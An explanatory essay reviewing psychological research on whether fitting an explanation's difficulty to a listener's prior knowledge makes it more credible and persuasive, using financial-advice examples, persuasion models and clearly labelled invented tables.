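# Does matching an explanation's complexity to the listener's sophistication make it more credible and more persuasive?

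## What the matching claim says and what would show it to be true

The matching claim is that people believe an explanation more, and think better of whoever gives it, when its difficulty fits what they already know about the subject. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026) summarises an older idea from educational psychology, aptitude-treatment interaction theory, which holds that people learn best when the teaching method suits their characteristics. The matching claim narrows those characteristics to prior knowledge and replaces learning with belief.

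A beginner with her first savings account and an analyst at an investment fund might both be advised not to put all their money in a few stocks. A plain version of the advice is, "If you put everything into a few companies and one of them fails, you lose a lot, so spread it out." A technical version is, "A concentrated portfolio carries idiosyncratic variance, which earns no premium because investors can diversify it away." (Idiosyncratic variance is the part of a share's ups and downs that is specific to that company, and a premium is the extra return investors get for bearing risk.) If the matching claim is right, the beginner will find the plain version more persuasive and the analyst will find the technical one more persuasive. This is plausible but not certain, since the analyst might find the plain version perfectly convincing, and the beginner might be impressed by words she cannot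 follow.

### Complexity

Complexity here means how much prior knowledge an explanation demands through its vocabulary, sentences and ideas. An explanation can easily be hard in one of these ways and simple in another. "Eschew undiversified equity exposure" expresses an easy idea in hard words. "The savings that a firm you picked, if it failed, would wipe out belong in many firms" uses only common words, but its center-embedding, where one clause interrupts another, makes the reader hold the start of the sentence in mind. "Nobody pays you for a risk you could have shed for free" is short and plain, but a reader needs a fair amount of finance theory to see why it is true.

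Difficult sentence structure fits the definition least well, because it strains memory more than knowledge and may strain experts too. But it does affect understanding. According to MIT's account of research by its cognitive scientists, center-embedding (placing one clause inside another) hurt comprehension of legal contracts the most, and unnecessary jargon made it worse.

Many studies measure complexity with a readability formula. Most of the English formulas share a form that *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) sets out:

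$$F = c_0 + c_1\,\mathrm{ASL} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(w_i)$$

ASL is the average sentence length, N is the number of words, and f gives each word a score, such as its number of syllables or whether it counts as "long". The formula doesn't measure how difficult the ideas are, so it would rate the sentence about shedding risk for free as easy reading. Such formulas can also rate easy words as hard. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald (2014) examined how the Fog Index, which is based on sentence length and long words, rates the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. Most of the words it counted as "complex" were ones like "company", "operations" and "management", which readers of these reports easily understand.

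People judge an explanation's level by more than the words and sentences that readability formulas measure. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) classified the reasons people gave for placing 90 explanations at elementary, high-school or graduate level. People mentioned wording most often, but for the two higher levels they also frequently mentioned the background a reader would need, for instance that a concept first appears in undergraduate chemistry. On 180 summaries of scientific papers that a science writer had prepared at three levels, a standard Flesch grade formula had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the intended level (1 would be perfect agreement), while a large language model's own judgments reached 0.57. An experiment that varies a formula score therefore varies words and sentences, but perhaps not the ideas.

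### Sophistication and the gap

Sophistication is how much the listener already knows about the subject. A researcher can test it, ask people to rate their own, or infer it from their schooling, and the choice changes who counts as an expert. In *Financial Decision‐Making, Financial Literacy, and Cognitive Function*, participants rated their own financial literacy at 5.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 90 percent correctly answered the test questions on compound interest and inflation, but only 56 percent correctly answered the one on spreading risk, which is the subject of the advice above, and 27 percent the one on bond prices. Matching the advice to self-ratings will therefore give some of these people an explanation that assumes knowledge they lack. Self-ratings may also reflect something other than knowledge. The meta-analysis *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (2010) found that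 they tracked motivation and satisfaction more closely than learning.

Schooling is a rougher measure of sophistication. In *Age, gender, and financial literacy in Japan*, a study of nearly 24,000 people, those with a university degree scored 2.2 points higher on a financial literacy test than those who had stopped at high school, with age, income and wealth held constant. Financial education was associated with a further 0.8 points. A degree therefore predicts financial knowledge but doesn't guarantee it, and a professor of medieval history may well know little about stocks.

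With both quantities on one scale, the match is a subtraction. Let c be the level of the message and s the level of the listener:

$$g = c - s$$

A message is matched when g = 0, above-level when g is positive and below-level when g is negative. The hard part is putting messages and listeners on a common scale. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, a study of chatbots at MIT, Ross, So and Lo (2026) built a seven-step scale that runs from "don't put all your eggs in one basket" to the vocabulary of quantitative analysts. They placed people on it by their own estimate of where they ranked among investors. A single number like this combines the difficulty of words, sentences and ideas, so two messages with the same g can be hard in different ways.

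### Persuasive in what sense?

"More persuasive" covers several outcomes that people often treat as one. Perceived credibility is how believable the listener finds a message and its speaker. Judgements of the speaker include both competence and honesty or goodwill, and one can improve without the other. *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) tested how simple wording affects what readers think of scientists. In its third experiment, simple wording raised perceived intelligence, but the gain was only marginally significant for credibility and not significant for trustworthiness.

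Comprehension differs from both credibility and the feeling of having understood. In *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics*, readers rated simplified texts as easier than the originals, but their accuracy improved significantly on only one of five true-or-false questions, from 52 to 78 percent correct. The simplification therefore looked more successful in the readers' ratings than in their test results.

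Belief change is the difference between a person's agreement with a statement before and after the message. The beginner can understand the advice about stocks but reject it, perhaps because her uncle got rich from one company's stock. She can also accept the advice but leave her money where it is, so behaviour is a separate outcome, which questionnaires do not measure.

The matching claim does not cover whether the listener's new belief is true. If fitting the explanation to the listener helps a good adviser persuade, it should help the seller of a bad fund just as much. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false belief directly by counting how often people accepted an AI system's wrong answer. For each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer at once, might solve it given time, or could not solve it. Those who thought they might solve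 it seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a brief explanation of where the answer came from.

### Four rival claims

The matching claim competes with three others, and each has some evidence or at least some practice behind it.

The simplicity claim holds that simpler is better for everyone. *From Complexity to Clarity* calls this the simpler-is-better hypothesis and links it to the finding that easy reading feels good, a feeling people may take as a sign of truth. *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* takes this approach in medicine. It argues for plain consent forms for all patients, noting that about half of American adults read at the eighth-grade level while most forms are written above the tenth-grade level.

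The impressiveness claim is that complexity persuades everyone because it sounds like expertise. Writers often behave as if this were true. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 80 people, who did not have to be lawyers, to write some passages as lawmakers drafting a criminal law and others as tour guides describing such a law to foreign visitors. The same people used more center-embedded clauses when writing as lawmakers, although the content was about equally complex, and the researchers interpreted the convoluted style as a signal of authority. This is evidence about how writers behave, not about whether readers are impressed.

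Studies of explanation often use "simple" in a different sense, so they may be less relevant to both claims than they seem. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall in which a woman has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. Participants preferred pregnancy, one cause for all three symptoms, to a separate cause for each. This preference for fewer causes is little evidence about the effects of vocabulary or background knowledge. Other experiments, in more natural settings, found that people were more satisfied with complex explanations, though being satisfied with an explanation is different from believing it. *Explainable agency* (2024) reports the same general preference from work by Lim and Oppenheimer.

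The matching claim appears in research on explaining AI systems to their users. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that the right complexity depends on what needs explaining and on the users' capacity, and that experts tolerate more complexity in their own field.

The last version, which might be called the floor claim, is that any explanation will do if it isn't below the listener's level. On this view, listeners forgive an explanation that goes somewhat over their heads, but they mark down a speaker who seems to know less than they do. Ross and colleagues explain their own results roughly this way.

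For a general audience, the simplicity claim and the matching claim lead to nearly the same advice, which is probably one reason they get confused. American adults answered 47 percent of 28 personal-finance questions correctly in the TIAA Institute's *A decade of tracking financial literacy in America* (2026). On questions about risk, scores ranged from 33 to 39 percent depending on generation, according to Financial Planning's *Understanding risk remains a major investor blind spot*. When most listeners know little about the subject, matching them means simplifying, but the two claims lead to different advice for experts.

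### The crossover test

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns novices and experts to read either the plain or the technical advice, then measures, in points, how much their beliefs change. The numbers here are invented.

| Average belief change | Simple version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40 | 30 |
| Experts | 10 | 20 |

Novices move 10 points less with the complex version than with the simple one, and experts move 10 points more. Psychologists call this a crossover interaction because the better version differs between the two groups. Matched listeners move 30 points on average and mismatched listeners move 20, so matching helps here. A researcher who ignored the listeners' level would miss this effect, because each version averages 25 points across the two groups.

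If simplicity is always better, both novices and experts respond better to the simple version, and if complexity always impresses, both respond better to the complex one. On the floor claim, novices respond equally well to either version, while experts respond better to the complex one. In all three cases, one version works at least as well as the other for everyone, so a speaker gains nothing from knowing who is listening. Only a crossover, in which novices respond better to the simple version and experts to the complex one, supports the matching claim.

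An average advantage for matched listeners is not enough to show that the matching claim is true. If one cell of the table changed so that experts moved 20 points with either version, matched listeners would still move more on average, 30 points against 25, but the speaker could give everyone the simple version and lose nothing. Real results often follow this pattern. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes an experiment in which worked examples (problems with the solution written out step by step) helped less knowledgeable students more than practice did, but made no significant difference for more knowledgeable students.

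Lawyers reading contracts are a good test case because they are experts and legalese is their own professional language. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that laypeople recalled about 38 percent of a contract in legalese and 45 to 50 percent of a plain-English version, while lawyers went from about 45 percent to over 50. Lawyers also said they would be more likely to hire whoever wrote the plain version. *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a post on the contract-drafting blog Adams Drafting, calls the study misleading because of flaws in its design. Even if the study is sound, it compares words and sentences with the content held fixed, so it leaves open whether experts want harder ideas.

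The crossover test is best known from the dispute over learning styles, the theory that "visual" learners should get pictures and "auditory" learners should get speech. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Learning Styles*. Their criteria require researchers to sort learners into groups, assign teaching methods at random, give everyone the same final test, and find that each group does better with its own method. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, pooled 21 studies with 1,712 participants. Matching produced an average gain of about 0.31 standard deviations, but only 26 percent of the learning measures showed a crossover. Other matching claims could fail the test in the same way, though the analogy is limited because the effect of prior knowledge on learning is much less disputed than that of learning styles. Pashler and colleagues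 also cautioned that many versions of the learning-styles idea "have simply not been tested at all".

Random assignment matters as much as the crossover. In a second invented table, the version makes no difference, and novices are easier to persuade.

| Average belief change | Simple version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 50 |
| Experts | 25 | 25 |

Now suppose a study gives the simple, below-level message only to experts, because no message is below a novice's level. It compares them with a matched group that is half novices and half experts. The experts move 25 points and the matched group moves 37.5, so the study reports a 12.5-point penalty for giving people a message below their level. The penalty comes entirely from who was in each group. The same design would give the above-level message only to novices, who move 50 points, and would report a 12.5-point bonus for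 complexity.

An experiment can easily mix up the effect of a mismatch with the effect of the listener's sophistication. Ross and colleagues, for example, required a gap of at least three steps between message and listener. On a seven-step scale, only people on steps four to seven can get a message that far below their level, and only people on steps one to four can get one that far above it. The remedy is to compare experts who got the simple version with experts who got the complex one, and then to do the same for novices.

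## Why matching might work: being understood and seeming competent

An explanation can fail to persuade because the listener doesn't follow it, or because she follows it and still disagrees. William McGuire, an American social psychologist, built a model of persuasion on this distinction in the late 1960s. He called the first step reception, which covers paying attention to a message and understanding it. The second step is yielding, which means accepting what the message says. In its simplest form the model multiplies the chances of the two:

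$$P(\text{belief change}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{yielding})$$

If a listener has a 90 percent chance of understanding advice about shares and a 20 percent chance of accepting it once she understands it, the chance that it changes her mind is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent.

Choriki (1984), in *Source versus message cues in persuasion*, describes an earlier model from the Yale Communication Research Program that already included the steps of attention, comprehension and acceptance. McGuire's version is useful for the question of matching because it shows how a single trait of the listener can help one step and hurt another.

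### Knowledge helps understanding and hinders acceptance

Knowledge of the subject is one such trait. A fund analyst follows an argument about diversification more easily than a beginner does, but she also knows more facts that she could use to object to it.

Choriki describes a 1923 survey by Willey and Rice of students who had attended "Science vs Evolution", a lecture by the anti-evolution politician William Jennings Bryan. Students who had not studied evolution in a biology class moved towards creationism. Those who had studied it came away believing in evolution more firmly. Both groups heard the same speech, and presumably both could follow it, so the difference probably arose at the yielding step. But the students were not randomly assigned to biology classes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how religious their families were.

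*Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969), which reports two studies, gives a similar account of why more competent people respond differently to persuasion. It attributes the difference to counterarguing, or thinking up objections, and considers an effect through reception unlikely.

Other findings support the reception step. Schumacker (1981), as summarised by Choriki, grouped people by reading comprehension test score and concluded that persuasion increased with the ability to comprehend. Chaiken (1980) cites several studies, including Eagly and Warren's *Intelligence, Comprehension, and Opinion Change* (1976), as suggesting that understanding an argument well often makes people change their opinions more.

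These results don't have to conflict, because the balance between the two steps depends on how hard the message is. The numbers below are invented.

| Listener | Yielding | Reception, hard message | Belief change, hard message | Reception, simple message | Belief change, simple message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
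| Expert | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The hard message persuades the intermediate listener most, because the novice is often lost and the expert is seldom convinced. Almost everyone understands the simple message, so its effect depends mainly on how readily each listener yields, and the novice is persuaded most.

Rhodes and Wood (1992) tested the model in *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, a meta-analysis. People of lower intelligence changed their minds more than people of higher intelligence, which resembles the simple-message column of the table. There were too few data to test the model's more distinctive prediction, that people of middling intelligence move most when the message is harder. For self-esteem, people in the middle did move most. Intelligence is also only a rough substitute for knowledge of the subject.

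### Why the model gives no best level

McGuire's model predicts which listeners a given message will move most. The matching claim concerns which message will move a given listener most, and here the model has a much less interesting answer. Using c for the level of the message and s for the level of the listener, as before, the simple form of the model is:

$$P(c, s) = R(c - s) \times Y(s)$$

In this model, persuasion depends on reception (how well the listener takes in the message) and yielding (how readily they accept it). Reception falls as the message gets harder relative to the listener's sophistication, while yielding depends only on the listener. The speaker can change only reception, which is highest when the message is simplest, so the simplest message is the most persuasive for experts as well as novices.

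In the invented table, too, all three listeners move more with the simple message, so there is no crossover, but the novice gains 0.40 and the expert only 0.02.

For the best level of complexity to be above the simplest, a second factor must work against simplicity. One candidate is how competent the speaker seems. An analyst who is told only not to put all her eggs in one basket may decide that the adviser doesn't know much more than that. There is some evidence that plain speech makes a speaker seem less competent.

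The other possible reason is that a short, plain explanation usually leaves out content that might have convinced the analyst. She may want to know how many shares are enough, or what happens to a diversified portfolio in a crash, when most shares fall together.

If experts discount plain messages, the remedy depends on the reason. If the messages lack content, the speaker can put it back and keep the plain words. If the plain words sound amateurish, only more technical language will help.

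### Two curves and a peak

A small calculation shows how a second force produces a best level. Let g be the gap c − s, as before. Let the chance of understanding be

$$R(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,g-2}}$$

and let apparent competence, on a scale from 0 to 1, be

$$K(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g+2)}}$$

Suppose that persuasion is proportional to R × K, where R is how well the listener understands the message and K is how competent the speaker seems, so that persuasion requires both. R is close to 1 for easy messages and falls to one half when the message is two steps above the listener's level. K is close to 1 for hard messages and falls to one half when the message is two steps below that level.

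| Gap g | R | K | R × K |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (below-level) | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0 (matched) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| +3 (above-level) | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

The product is highest when the message matches the listener, and it falls equally in either direction. The peak is fairly flat. A message one step off still reaches 0.70, and one two steps off reaches 0.49. If real listeners are anything like this, an experiment that compares slightly mismatched messages with matched ones will find little difference. This is a reason to require a large mismatch, as Ross and colleagues did with their minimum of three steps.

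Now suppose that understanding falls off slowly as the message gets harder, perhaps because listeners can pick up the gist from context:

$$R(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.3(g-6)}}$$

With K unchanged, the results are:

| Gap g | R | K | R × K |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (below-level) | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0 (matched) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| +3 (above-level) | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The message below the listener's level loses two thirds of its effect, while the one above it loses hardly any. The peak also moves to almost one step above the listener's level. Ross and colleagues report a similar asymmetry for their chatbot.

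The curves are illustrative. Nobody has fitted them to data, and their steepness was chosen to show what can happen. Using them also means assuming that novices and experts have the same two curves and that the two quantities multiply, and either assumption could be wrong.

The exercise does clarify what the rival claims disagree about. If K is flat, so that speaking plainly doesn't make the speaker seem less competent, the product follows R and the simplest message does best, which is the simplicity claim. If R is flat, the product follows K and the most complex message does best, which is the impressiveness claim. If both curves are steep, the result is the matching claim. If K is steep and R is gentle, the result is close to the floor claim, that only a message below the listener's level does much harm.

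How quickly R falls probably depends as much on the setting as on the listener. Choriki reports that Chaiken and Eagly (1976) found video most effective when the content was easy to understand. This is likely because a viewer can't go back over a hard sentence the way a reader can. Someone talking with a chatbot can ask what a word means, so R should fall even more slowly there.

### When the listener can't judge the argument

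In McGuire's model, a listener who understands nothing never changes her mind, because reception is zero and so is the product. But people do accept things they don't understand, as when a patient takes a drug on her doctor's word. Around 1980, psychologists developed two closely related theories, often called two-route or dual-process theories, to explain this.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model places people on a continuum by how much they think about a message. Those who think about it a lot take the central route and weigh the arguments, while those who think about it little take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's status or likeability. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes systematic processing, the careful evaluation of content, from heuristic processing, the use of rules of thumb such as "experts are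 usually right". In her model, people can do both at once.

Which route someone takes depends on motivation and ability. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) studied motivation by telling students about a new exam policy that would take effect either soon enough to affect them or in ten years. Students the policy wouldn't affect relied mainly on the source's expertise, while those it would affect paid more attention to the arguments.

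An explanation's complexity and the listener's sophistication affect her ability to process it. A listener may care about her savings and still be unable to assess a claim about idiosyncratic variance. Briñol and Petty, in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, say that people who want to know the truth but cannot process a message are likely to look for cues related to accuracy, such as the credibility of the source. Their examples of obstacles to processing are distraction and noise, but an explanation above the listener's level should have much the same effect.

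Unlike McGuire's product, this account predicts that the effect of difficulty depends on how good the argument is. Obscurity makes a strong argument less persuasive, because the listener misses what is good about it, but it may make a weak argument more persuasive. Suppose a salesman tells a beginner, "This fund did well for three years, so it will keep doing well." She may well notice the gap in the reasoning. If he tells her instead that "trailing three-year alpha evidences persistent manager skill", she can't check the reasoning, so she goes by his title and his confidence. (Alpha is return beyond what the market and the risk taken would explain.) Chaiken notes a parallel in research on distraction, which often makes people easier to persuade by interfering with their ability to criticise the message.

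On this view, matching helps honest speakers with good arguments and hurts speakers with bad ones. This is more encouraging than the simple matching claim, which implies that matching helps the seller of a bad fund as much as anyone. But it holds only if the listener can spot a bad argument once she understands the words, and novices often can't.

*Persuasion and Pragmatics* describes a model called the guru effect, in which a credible source biases how people interpret ambiguous material. A listener who trusts the speaker may read something sensible into a sentence that has no clear meaning, and then agree with her own interpretation.

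The two theories also bear on how long belief change lasts. Briñol and Petty write that attitudes people form through careful thinking come with supporting reasons and so should be stronger. Two explanations could therefore produce the same belief change on a questionnaire a minute later but quite different beliefs a month later.

### Experiments on difficulty and argument strength

One experiment with 120 participants tested the central prediction. Participants received either strong or weak arguments, in an easy or a difficult version. The strength of the arguments made less difference when they were difficult, as the two-route theories predict. The researchers also tested a causal chain that the theories suggest, from difficulty through people's thoughts to their attitudes, but it fit the data only after they revised it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the prediction than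 for the explanation.

Difficult sentences can also make an advertisement less persuasive, even when its ideas stay the same. *The relation between syntactic complexity and advertising persuasiveness* reports an experiment that crossed complex and simple syntax with strong and weak claims. Readers thought of more supporting arguments for the strong claims when the syntax was simple, and complex syntax made those claims less persuasive.

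The theories also predict that people rely more on who is speaking when a message is hard to understand. Hafer, Reynolds and Obertynski (1996) tested this in *Message Comprehensibility and Persuasion*, using complex legal language in appeals that went against what laypeople believed. People judged the message on its merits when it was easy to understand, but gave more weight to the speaker's status when it was hard. Choriki reports a related result from Miller, Maruyama and colleagues (1976), who varied how fast a speaker talked. Fast talk from a credible speaker was the most persuasive combination, and fast talk from one with low credibility was the least. Fast speech is harder to follow, so this could be the same mechanism, although faster speakers also seemed more credible in general.

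Obertynski's (1996) master's thesis, *The effects of language complexity in a counterattitudinal appeal to laypeople*, shows how hard it is to run this kind of test. In the study, 167 undergraduates listened to a speech on a legal issue, from a high-status or low-status speaker, in simple or complex wording, with strong or weak arguments. The attempt to make the arguments differ in strength failed, so she could test only wording and status. There was still some sign that listeners scrutinised the simply worded speech more, because their attitudes were related to both their favourable and unfavourable thoughts, whereas with complex wording they were related only to the favourable ones. Men and women also reacted differently, possibly because of a controversial local plea bargain around the time of the study. Obertynski concluded that cognitive models of persuasion may not apply very well to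 issues that arouse strong emotions.

A critic might say that this failed manipulation illustrates a problem with the theory itself. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes an objection by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. Researchers in this tradition define a strong argument by its effect on people who think carefully. If a supposedly strong argument fails to persuade careful thinkers, the researchers can always conclude that it wasn't strong after all, so no result counts against the theory. O'Keefe compares the prediction that strong arguments persuade careful thinkers to finding that bachelors are unmarried. The objection seems right about that prediction, but it is weaker against claims about difficulty, because researchers can check separately whether people understood the message.

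A study of US Supreme Court decisions poses a bigger problem for the two-route theories. Some scholars have suggested that judges can raise support for their decisions by writing in complex language. *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions* (Hansford and Coe, 2019) reports a survey experiment that varied the language describing two decisions and the cues about where they came from. For the less polarising decision, complex language could lower acceptance, and it also made the source cues matter less. The first finding counts against the claim that complex language impresses readers. The second is the opposite of what Hafer and colleagues found, and of the two-route prediction that readers who struggle with a text will rely more on its source.

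Perhaps some people who find a text hard disengage and stop using any of the information that comes with it. An experiment on how people judge policies is consistent with this. People who agreed with a policy, or had no view about it, rated it higher when the description was simple. People who disagreed with it rated it less harshly when the description was complex. The researchers interpreted this to mean that people give complex information less weight. If so, a message above people's level mostly leaves their views unchanged, which is a problem for anyone trying to correct a false belief.

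### What knowledgeable listeners respond to

All of these experiments varied the message, and most studied laypeople. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, grouped participants by how much they knew. They gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts they believed about preserving the environment and two minutes to list related things they had done. Students who listed fewer than four items in total formed the low-knowledge group, and those who listed more than six formed the high-knowledge group.

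A week or two later, each student read an interview with a biology graduate student who was not strongly in favour of preservation. The strong version of his arguments cited facts from credible sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while the weak version cited, for example, the opinions of a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. Each came in a short form and a long form, which was about twice the length but gave essentially the same information. The vocabulary was about equally hard in all four versions.

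The table gives students' opinions afterwards on a 15-point scale, adjusted for their opinions beforehand. A higher number means students had moved further towards the speaker's view. Each figure is a simple average of two group means that Wood and colleagues report.

| Knowledge | Long message | Short message | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
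| High | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Students who knew little responded to length rather than to the quality of the arguments, and students who knew a lot did the reverse. The less knowledgeable students' apparent preference for weak arguments was not statistically significant. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because each cell had only 8 to 14 students. The overall test of whether the effect of argument strength depended on knowledge fell just short of significance, and the same test for length was further off. Students who knew more also tended to care more about the topic, so motivation may explain part of the difference. But how much students could list about a different topic, psychological research, did not predict how much their views on the environment changed, so the measure seems to have captured knowledge of the subject rather than a general trait.

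In the experiment, high-knowledge students recalled an average of 2.73 of the three arguments and low-knowledge students 2.49, so reception was nearly complete in both groups, as one would expect with easy wording. The more knowledgeable students changed their views less overall. This is again the simple-message case in McGuire's model, in which differences in persuasion come mostly from differences in yielding.

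Wood and colleagues varied a message's length and evidence but not its difficulty, so they did not test matching. Their results still cast doubt on the idea that simple messages fail with experts because the speaker seems less competent. Students at all levels of knowledge rated the speaker as more expert when his message was long, but only those who knew little were also more persuaded by it. Apparent competence works as a cue, and cues should matter least to people who can judge the argument for themselves. If the same holds for difficulty, plain wording might lower an analyst's opinion of the adviser without making the advice any less convincing to her.

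A speaker's apparent expertise could still matter to knowledgeable listeners. Briñol and Petty point out that someone who is thinking hard can treat it as evidence. An expert might also stop listening to a speaker who sounds like a beginner before reaching the arguments. But the more natural reading is that knowledgeable people care about content. The strong arguments in the experiment were strong because they came with facts from credible sources, and people often cut such details first when they simplify an explanation. A plain version that kept them should do about as well with experts as a technical one.

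## Matching to knowledge, to the taste for thinking, or to the subject itself

The right level of complexity for an explanation can depend on what the listener knows, as the matching claim says, but also on how much she enjoys thinking or how complicated the subject is. An experiment on one of these factors can easily measure the effect of another by accident.

Matching an explanation to the listener's knowledge can mean giving an expert less detail. Suppose an analyst with two minutes before a meeting asks a colleague whether a fund is well diversified, and he says, "No, it's one big bet on interest rates." The answer is short and uses ordinary words, but a beginner would also need to know how a fund with two hundred holdings can amount to a single bet. Cutting steps can therefore make an explanation harder to follow as well as shorter.

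*Explainable agency* describes a system that explains the conclusions of a reasoning program, such as that a ship was fishing illegally, and can remove detail in stages. Five people with a defence background compared shorter and longer versions of its explanations. They mostly rated the longer version one or two points higher on a seven-point scale, but complained when it repeated facts or spelled out trivial steps. One welcomed a footnote defining "illegal fishing activities", because the technical definition did not require any fish to be involved. Five people are too few to establish much, but their comments suggest that experts want the information they lack and find the rest a nuisance.

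### The taste for thinking

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It differs from knowledge, since a keen chess player may love hard problems and know nothing about bonds.

See, Petty and Evans (2009) separated the taste for thinking from ability by changing only whether a message was labeled complex or simple. The label didn't affect how hard the text was to understand, so any difference it caused had to come from motivation. People who enjoy thinking processed the message more when it was labeled complex.

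A label that makes people think harder about a message should make a strong argument more persuasive and a weak one less persuasive. Researchers in this tradition usually measure processing by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones, then comparing how far the two groups' opinions move. For example, if strong arguments move readers by 12 points and weak ones by 4, the readers were probably thinking about the arguments. If the figures are 8 and 7, they probably weren't.

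This is a problem for studies that credit the success of a matched message to knowledge, because people who know a lot about a subject probably also tend to enjoy thinking about it. In the experiment by Wood and colleagues, for example, the better-informed students also cared more about the topic. If analysts respond better to technical advice than to plain advice, they may have the knowledge to appreciate it, or they may take its technical look as a sign that it's worth their effort. In the second case, labeling the plain version "advanced" might work just as well. A study could separate the two explanations by measuring both knowledge and need for cognition, and by varying the label separately from the text. The label experiment doesn't show that motivation explains the earlier results, only that a study measuring knowledge alone can't rule it out. Self-ratings of knowledge make the problem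 worse, since they partly track motivation.

The taste for thinking also seems to matter when the material is actually difficult. *Ideas worth spreading* reports 12 field and laboratory studies of TED talks. Talks that covered more topics were less popular, because they were harder to process and so less interesting. The effect was weaker among viewers high in need for cognition. But a talk's popularity doesn't show whether viewers believed it.

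The label "advanced" may well attract a beginner who enjoys difficulty, but she still won't know what "idiosyncratic variance" means. Technical language would suit her taste for thinking but exceed her knowledge, and in the two-route theories, careful thinking takes ability as well as motivation.

It is probably better to ask for more effort without asking for more knowledge. The adviser could have her work out what happens if she splits her money between two companies, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, when the failures are independent. Her chance of losing everything falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while her chance of losing at least half rises from 10 percent to 19 percent. She has to think about whether that is a good trade, but the only knowledge she needs is arithmetic.

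Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, point out that rhetorical questions make unmotivated people think more but disrupt people who are already thinking hard. They also describe an experiment by Cancela, Briñol and Petty (2014) in which some participants read a message for enjoyment and others read it to be well informed. Reading for enjoyment increased thinking among people promised a low reward for their analysis and reduced it among people promised a high one. Whether a feature suits a listener may therefore depend on her purpose, which can change from one day to the next.

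### Complicated events and complicated answers

Some subjects seem to need longer explanations whoever is listening. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, proposed that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They used this idea to reconcile two sets of findings. In a laboratory task by Tania Lombrozo, people explained an alien's symptoms and preferred one disease to two, unless the two-disease explanation was at least ten times more probable. Zemla and colleagues asked real questions, such as why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy, and people preferred answers that gave more reasons.

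To test this, the researchers wrote short reports about fictional events, such as a university having a great year. The simple version contained one piece of good news and the complex version contained three. They asked 286 people how complex a satisfying explanation would have to be, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average answer was 4.95 for simple events and 5.59 for complex ones. When another 201 people wrote their own explanations, they used about 26 words for simple events and 31 for complex ones. Raters judged the explanations of complex events to be more complex, but the two sets barely differed in reading grade or number of causes.

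The experiment that matters most for matching had 523 people rate how satisfied they were with a selection of these explanations. For complex events, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for each extra point of explanation complexity. For simple events it rose by 0.24. In symbols, with E equal to 1 for a complex event and 0 for a simple one, the gain from each extra point of complexity was

$$0.24 + 0.28E$$

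This gain was positive even for simple events, so there was no crossover. People liked complex explanations in general, and liked them more for complex events, so a speaker who wanted to satisfy everyone would always give the complex explanation. Lim and Oppenheimer call this modest support for their hypothesis, which seems right.

It's also not clear that people liked complexity itself. Among the explanations people had written, the raters' complexity scores correlated 0.87 with word count but only 0.36 with reading grade, so "complex" mostly meant longer and more elaborate. Similarly, the poorly informed students in the experiment by Wood and colleagues were more persuaded by a longer message with the same content. A final study of 253 people kept the event descriptions equally long and made some of them complex by mixing good news with bad. People again expected the complex events to need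 more complex explanations (5.67 versus 5.15). The length of the event descriptions can't explain this result, but the participants never read an explanation, so the study doesn't show what they would have liked about one. All the studies concerned satisfaction rather than belief.

The main study in *Explainable agency* found a limit to the general preference for longer explanations. It analysed ratings by 111 members of the public, who saw a shorter and a longer explanation of the same conclusion side by side. In 10 of the 18 pairings, they rated the longer one significantly higher on all five questions, including whether it was trustworthy. But the longest version did no better than one that left out only repeated facts and the most basic logical steps, and 65 percent of the people who compared these two said the longer one told them nothing new. For example, one explanation of a heatwave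 forecast included the fact that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25 degrees.

People did value the rules that connected the facts, for example why certain conditions lead to fog. But the researchers found that whether a rule was helpful or obvious varied with the scenario and the person. So matching an explanation to its subject can't replace matching it to the listener. A complicated subject has more steps, but the listener's knowledge determines which ones a speaker can skip.

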